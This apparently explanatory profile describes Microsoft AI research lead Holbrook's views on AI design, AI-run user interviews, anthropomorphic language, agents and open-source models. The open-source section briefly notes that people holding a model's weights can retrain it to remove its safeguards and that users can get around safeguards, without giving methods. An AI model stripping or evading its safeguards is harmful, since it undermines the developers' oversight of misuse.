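Holbrook has banned his group at Microsoft from using trip planning as an example of what AI could do for people, and he encourages every team outside the travel business to do the same. He told Awkward Silences that teams fall back on the example because most of their members have money for trips and only need to decide where to go. They end up designing for people whose lives are already great and making those lives "1% greater".

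Holbrook would rather help someone who is stuck in financial trouble, wants to understand a difficult subject, or is struggling with a relationship they want to preserve. His researchers ask people about their problems and their aspirations, including what kind of person they want to be. He thinks it is bad research to tell people about a new AI capability and ask for their opinion.

This helps teams choose a problem to solve, which was the main gap readers had found in the Guidebook. People can talk about their debts or their marriage without knowing anything about AI, but the team still has to work out whether AI can help.

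Poor advice about debt can also do more harm than a poor hotel recommendation, because someone could lose their home rather than just have a bad weekend. A team that weighs risks against benefits, as Holbrook describes, therefore needs much better evidence for a debt adviser than for a trip planner.

He also wants teams to look for fans, because many people who use AI find it merely fine. He defines fans as people who would be heartbroken if the product went away. A team should find out why, since a person may love a product because it has improved their life or because they can no longer manage without it.

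### Forecasts and lasting needs

Technology companies often commission "visions" of what their products might become. Holbrook has seen these go from looking ten years ahead to five, and then to two or three. He told Awkward Silences that if he had guessed at any point in his AI career what would matter two or three years later, he would have been "wildly wrong", and he thinks forecasting is getting harder. His team was moving toward looking about a year ahead. He now prefers a general direction to a detailed vision. A commitment to augmentation, for example, can still apply when the model changes.

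He was less cautious in his conference conversation, which Dovetail published in June 2025. He predicted that in a year, or maybe two, researchers would commonly feed an interview to an AI model as the participant spoke, and have a prototype ready for that person to try in the second half of the session. He was sure that the pace of work would stay high, because it had never returned to its old speed after earlier shifts such as the web, mobile phones and the cloud. His doubts are mainly about which products and abilities will matter.

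He is selective about AI news for the same reason. He says nobody can keep up with all of it, and a researcher has to develop a sense of what will last. His example of lasting work is the 2020 paper on few-shot learning that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. He values it partly for what it showed about scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as developers make them larger and train them on more data.

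Holbrook expects human needs to outlast any of this, and names accomplishment, connection and self-worth as needs far older than computers. In the Awkward Silences interview, he also said that he still believed in the *People + AI Guidebook* and often returned to it, and that its creators had got many useful things right "that hold". He was judging his own work, and the latest version he mentioned, from 2021, predates ChatGPT. Still, its advice on calibrated trust applies to a chatbot at least as well as to a running app. He also recommended Microsoft's HAX Toolkit, which he found similar in approach and very practical.

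### Who controls AI

Holbrook describes himself as "terminally optimistic". He told Awkward Silences that most things have improved over time, and he hopes AI will help people think more deeply and ask better questions. He recommends *Pessimists Archive*, a newsletter that collects alarmed newspaper articles about technologies that people now use happily. He thinks people should listen to pessimists but remember that pessimism tends to sound smarter than it is. The newsletter is weak evidence for optimism because it covers technologies that turned out well, rather than ones like asbestos or leaded gasoline, where pessimism was warranted.

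His biggest worry is who will control AI and what their motives will be. He fears that a few companies will have abilities that nobody else has, and he wants lots of startups. He thinks the best protection is open source, along with wider access and other ways of decentralizing control. He loved Meta's open-source approach when he worked there, and expects every company to do something similar at some point.

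His profile on the Awkward Silences episode page describes him as an early-stage investor in AI, AI hardware and climate, among other things, without naming the companies. As an investor in young AI companies, he could profit from the competition he wants. But he also works for Microsoft, one of the large companies that would benefit from consolidation.

In AI, "open source" often means publishing a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that others can run and modify it on their own computers. A company that keeps its weights private can raise prices, change how the model behaves or cut off a customer. A customer with a copy of the weights can keep using the old version. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in Fortune (2026) that open-source AI lets governments and companies own the infrastructure they build on. Sendfull's *This is AI's dial-up moment*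 presents open-source AI as a way to avoid a "corporate singularity", in which a few organizations hold most of the power and personal data.

But nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. If criminals use a model that runs on its developer's computers to write malicious software, the developer can close their accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Criminals who have the weights can keep using the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they ask it to do.

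This is also a problem for Holbrook's view of risk. Companies can accept some unresolved risks at launch if they can fix mistakes later. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of that ability, so it has to foresee the serious misuses before release. That requirement is close to the standard Holbrook says the industry no longer follows.

Mozilla replies that openness can make AI safe and accountable, because anyone can "look under the hood". Outside researchers can test published weights without the developer's permission, and may find faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about. People defending computer systems can use the models too. Keeping weights private does not guarantee safety either, since users can get around safeguards and thieves can steal weights. These are good arguments against relying on secrecy, but a criminal who already has a copy of a model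 can keep using it after someone finds a fault.

The case for publishing is strongest when a model's abilities are already widely available, because one more such model adds little danger and gives people an alternative to the big suppliers. It is much weaker for the first model that could help someone carry out a serious attack. Publishing would also address only part of Holbrook's worry, because the largest models need expensive computers to run and the companies that train them still decide which ones to release.

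## Research with AI at Microsoft, and a change of mind about human-like language (2025–2026)

About eight months into his job at Microsoft, Holbrook said on Awkward Silences that UX researchers had taken up AI tools more slowly than he expected, and he wondered whether they were too hesitant. His own team had used almost none when he arrived. The team began to change around the time of that interview. His 2026 conversation with Kursat, about fifteen months into the effort, is the main source for how the team now works.

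Holbrook still led user research at Microsoft AI when he spoke at the University of Washington in March 2026 and when he talked to Kursat around mid-year. Also in March, Microsoft said in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Jacob Andreou would lead design, product, growth and engineering for the consumer and business versions of Copilot. It is unclear how this affected Holbrook's team, and no public source seems to confirm that he still held the post in December 2026.

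### Interviews run by AI

Holbrook divides his team's work into research on AI, which examines how products and the models inside them behave, and research with AI, which uses AI to do the research. A single study can be both. Outset, which sells software for AI-run interviews, describes one in which Microsoft AI compared Copilot with a competing product. Human researchers first interviewed people to learn what mattered to them, then chose qualities to measure, such as usefulness and clarity. A much larger group then tried both products, rated them on those qualities and explained the ratings to an AI interviewer, which adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. The method became known as UX evals.

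Christopher Monnier, a researcher on the team, told Outset that talking to 10 or 20 people was often good enough for other products, but that Copilot required far more because every conversation with it is different. If a fault affects 2% of users, 15 interviews have about a 26% chance of including anyone affected, while 500 interviews would include about ten such people. But a larger study would not make up for interviewing software that accepted vague answers a person would have questioned.

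Holbrook's team tested AI-run interviews by repeating a study it had already done. He told Kursat that the results were comparable and came faster, but he gave no figures and did not explain how the team judged the similarity. The earlier study was a sensible baseline because it could show what the new method missed. However, researchers who know the original findings may recognize them more easily the second time. A more convincing test would randomly assign participants to a human or an AI interviewer and have people who had not seen the earlier findings analyze the answers.

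Outset reports that changes based on the Copilot study raised retention, the share of people who keep using the product, by roughly 5%. This is an internal Microsoft estimate, published in a vendor's advertisement without an explanation of how the effect of these changes was separated from that of everything else happening to Copilot. The advertisement prints the same remark by Monnier twice, once with "thousands of people" and once with "hundreds". Neither Outset nor Holbrook offers an independent comparison of AI-led and human-led interviews, so the claim that they are equally good depends on statements by people who sell or use the software.

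### Experiments required, use optional

Under Holbrook's rule that "usage isn't mandatory; experimentation is", everyone on his team had to try AI but could stop using any tool that did not help. He says that every member has found some use for AI.

He and his design counterpart, Liz Danzico, also trained the studio's designers, researchers, writers and UX engineers in a program they called The Royal Academy of AI. They chose a silly name so that people would feel free to ask basic questions, such as what a "project" is in a code editor. Ang (2025), in *Microsoft AI’s design head wants her team to be AI-native*, reported that Danzico had set the end of the fiscal year as the deadline for this goal. That deadline could make it harder to turn a tool down than Holbrook's rule suggests, at least for the designers.

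The team made its first big discovery while dealing with fraud in its paid studies. People were lying to get in, and the vendor that supplied participants promised only to put the problem on its list. One of the researchers described a fraud detector to an AI coding tool, which wrote the program. Holbrook says this taught the team that it no longer had to wait for someone else to fix things. He does not say how accurate the detector is. The team has to make the same choice between errors that he and Lovejoy wrote about in 2017. A stricter detector would catch more liars but also turn away honest people whose answers looked odd, and the team might never find out who they were.

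Researchers later built software that shows where Copilot does better or worse than ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and gives the examples behind each score. One researcher turned the team's reports into websites where colleagues can explore the data. The sites were very popular, but Holbrook worries about their novelty and asks whether they help anyone decide what to do or only look good.

Letting everyone experiment eventually led to people making tools that nobody else used. At that point, Holbrook says, a leader has to pick something and put effort behind it. His team chose a shared research assistant, currently called "research collaborator". It draws on the team's past studies and on "skills", reusable instructions for AI agents that staff across Microsoft have written and shared.

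### "It's thinking"

For years Holbrook opposed anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it had a mind. He told Kursat that he has "almost entirely" changed his view. He now thinks most of this language does less harm than people suppose, because it lets people quickly tell each other what a machine is doing. If two people are waiting at a slow cash machine and one says it's thinking, neither believes that the machine has a mental state. Similarly, he will say that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "thought" some code was in one place when it was in another, without believing that Codex has an inner life.

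His research with Malle on how readily people infer intentions and desires may help explain why such phrases come so easily. People tend to make the same kind of inference about a machine that acts on its own.

Holbrook's cash machine example shows that people can use human-like language about a machine without being confused about minds. But nobody asks a cash machine for advice, and the human-like words come from the customer. A chatbot produces the words itself, often in the first person, for someone who may be asking about a debt or an illness. That person is more likely to misjudge what the chatbot can do than to believe it is conscious. After reading "I understand how hard this is", they may wrongly conclude that it has grasped their situation and would notice if its advice were wrong.

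The Codex example is more convincing. Someone who hears that Codex thought the code was elsewhere will rightly tell it where the code is, because the phrase leads people to expect something true. A line in Microsoft AI's *Mahsa Ershadi*, a profile of a UX researcher in the division, is harder to defend on those grounds. Ershadi describes the work as building "digital companions that truly understand and respond to the human experience". A customer who took this literally could rely on a companion for things it does badly, which is the over-trust that Holbrook warned against on Design of AI.

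Researchers say AI has a jagged frontier, meaning that it is excellent at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others that seem no harder. Holbrook told Kursat that a system will do so well that he slips into treating it fully as a person, and then it makes "the weirdest error" and he feels betrayed. He calls this the teammate trap. That he can fall into it even after twelve years in the field suggests that knowing a machine has no inner life doesn't protect people much.

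That does not prove that human-like language is to blame, since a long run of good answers could have the same effect. To find out which is responsible, a researcher could give two groups the same advice, some of it wrong, using human-like language for one group and impersonal language for the other. The researcher would then count how much of the wrong advice each group followed. Holbrook mentions no such evidence for his change of mind. He argues from ordinary conversation, which is a good guide to how colleagues talk about software but not to how software should talk to customers.

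He sees AI as somewhere between a tool and a teammate, but closer to a teammate. He also compares it to Alf, the television alien who lives with a human family, gets on well with them and occasionally tries to eat the cat.

### Interns and builders

Holbrook finds it funny that people often describe AI as an army of interns, because he has never met a problem at work that called for hundreds of people who don't know what they are doing. When he wrote this on Substack, in about half the comments readers took it as an attack on AI, and he had to explain that he only disliked the metaphor.

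Others had already objected to the comparison. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as arguing that thinking of AI as an intern makes people use it in "very constrained ways". Mollick preferred to compare it to an endlessly patient new coworker who forgets every conversation and whose abilities are unclear.

Holbrook gets more out of AI when he treats it as a senior researcher, telling it what he wants and leaving the method open. For example, he wrote little of the instructions for his tool that analyzes academic papers. He and the model used trial and error to develop a format that covers a paper's subject, its main claims, the evidence and how strong that evidence is. He also told the tool never to reach a dead end, so it always suggests other papers he has not seen. Every week, an AI agent also reviews their work together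 and writes itself new skills, without instructions about what they should be.

Comparing AI to a senior colleague is more useful for deciding how to instruct it than for deciding how to check its results. Managers usually check a trusted colleague's work less, but AI's odd errors are a reason to check its work more.

The comparison also fits something Holbrook wanted in 2025. He told Awkward Silences that the most valuable thing a senior researcher does for a junior one is to say "I think you want to ask this other thing". He wanted AI to do that for him, and thought it would help him more than using AI to do his existing work faster. The paper tool provides some of that help. It can lead him to research he would have missed, but that is different from telling him that he has asked the wrong question.

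In the same interview, he said he didn't want AI to pick out the themes in his notes, "because that's when I figure out what I think". He still loved coding responses, the slow work of sorting people's answers into categories, although colleagues assumed he was now too senior for it. A year later he told Kursat that AI had been really bad at this kind of analysis until a couple of months earlier. His objection still applies despite the improvement, because it was about what researchers learn by doing the reading themselves. It also applies to his paper tool, unless he uses it mainly to decide which papers to read in full.

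He dislikes the slogan "we're all builders now" even more, and gave a talk called "We're All Specialists Now" in reply. He is glad that everyone can build software, but rejects the idea that everyone will therefore do the same job. He thinks this idea appeals to employers who want interchangeable staff and would rather not pay for expertise. In his account, people develop a specialty and profit from it until it becomes cheap and common, then specialize in something that builds on it. He argues that someone who has studied a subject for 15 years should not throw that away because they can now code.

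This is a change of emphasis from 2025, when Holbrook told Awkward Silences that researchers were moving between subjects more often and should embrace becoming generalists. He was still looking for the right balance, though, and still hired people for particular expertise, such as how Gen Z uses generative AI. At the conference that Dovetail wrote up, the interviewer suggested that roles would collapse into "a generalized goo", and Holbrook answered with his prediction about new jobs. By 2026 he was mocking the "builder goo" himself. The two positions are compatible if a researcher can learn to build a prototype and still be valued mainly for research.

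Employers may not see it that way. Holbrook argued at the conference that as building gets cheaper, value moves to people who can find out what is worth building, which favors researchers. But he also agreed with the product consultant Marty Cagan that teams would shrink, by 20 to 30 percent in Cagan's estimate.

### The primitives a year later

At the Swell conference in Honolulu in 2025, Holbrook presented a set of "primitives", basic things that designers can build with AI. Kursat asked him a year later how they had fared. His answers covered seven:

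| Primitive | What people do with it | Holbrook's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with everything | Talk to AI inside whatever they are using | Chat is everywhere, but people still go to a few central apps for it |
| Semantic resize | Shorten or expand a text | Mainstream |
| Remix | Make a new version of existing material, such as a photo in another style | Spreading through better image models |
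| Format translation | Turn an article into a podcast or a video | Less common than he would like |
| Review and supervision | Check work that AI has done | Completely mainstream |
| Multiplayer | Use AI together with other people | "Still zero" |
| Attention | Keep track of several AI agents at once | "Exploded" |

These are one observer's impressions, and a few are too harsh. Holbrook says that nothing yet lets him turn what he is reading into a podcast for the car and then into a video at home. Google's NotebookLM could already make both from a document, so he lacked only an easy way to switch between them. He thinks format translation could be very important for education. He also thinks companies are missing an opportunity to use semantic resize for accessibility. His team has worked on adapting chatbot answers for neurodivergent people, and he says companies have not prioritized many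 easy improvements.

"Zero" is not literally true of multiplayer either, because Microsoft and OpenAI both introduced group conversations with their chatbots in late 2025. But Holbrook argues that most people still use AI alone, side by side, like toddlers who play near each other but not together. Research by his colleagues Ming-Li Chai and Rachele Benjamin found that people were improvising ways to make AI social because products did not support it well. He expects social uses to open up the biggest consumer markets.

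He does not explain why this has taken so long, but part of the difficulty is that a shared assistant raises problems that a chatbot with one user does not. For example, a couple might share an assistant to manage their budget. If one of them has told it privately about a debt, it has to decide whether to take the debt into account when the other asks what they can afford. If they disagree about a purchase, it has to decide whose instructions to follow.

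Review has spread faster than Holbrook might have wanted. He says people used to dread the blank page and now dread the full one, because they have to edit a document they did not write and cannot be sure is right. Some wonder whether they have saved any time. Agents make the problem worse. If each result takes 15 minutes to check, one person can check only four an hour, however many agents are running.

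### Agents and sensitivity

Holbrook compares working with several agents to being in a casino. Someone who switches between them never knows which has finished and which has failed, and the occasional success keeps the person coming back, as it does with a social media feed. He has noticed the same effect when he plays several games of online chess at once, which is exciting until he looks at a board and can't remember what he was trying to do.

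He thinks the only way to control this is for people to set broader goals and let the software manage more of the steps. But he immediately doubted his answer, joking that people would start even more agents to fill the time they saved.

His deeper worry is that agents distance people from everything they work on. A researcher who spends the day giving instructions and skimming results may get plenty done but feel "a little numb", as people do after an hour of scrolling. He therefore advises researchers and designers to become more sensitive to what people need, to the quality of the product and to their teammates. He offers this instead of the common advice to "have taste", and thinks people wrongly treat taste as fixed.

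Some of Holbrook's habits as a manager serve the same purpose. In 2025 he had video producers on his team who were working to let any colleague watch or contact a customer at any time. When someone is burned out, he asks what they last made and whom they last helped. He tells his staff not to answer messages on vacation, because their experiences outside work make them interesting as researchers.

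The advice is hard to reconcile with interviews run by AI, which remove the researcher from the conversation. Holbrook had told Awkward Silences that face-to-face interviews would become more valuable as AI took over more of the work, since some insights "can't be found any other way". In the Copilot study, though, Microsoft's researchers talked to people themselves before the software took over, and those conversations determined what it asked everyone else.
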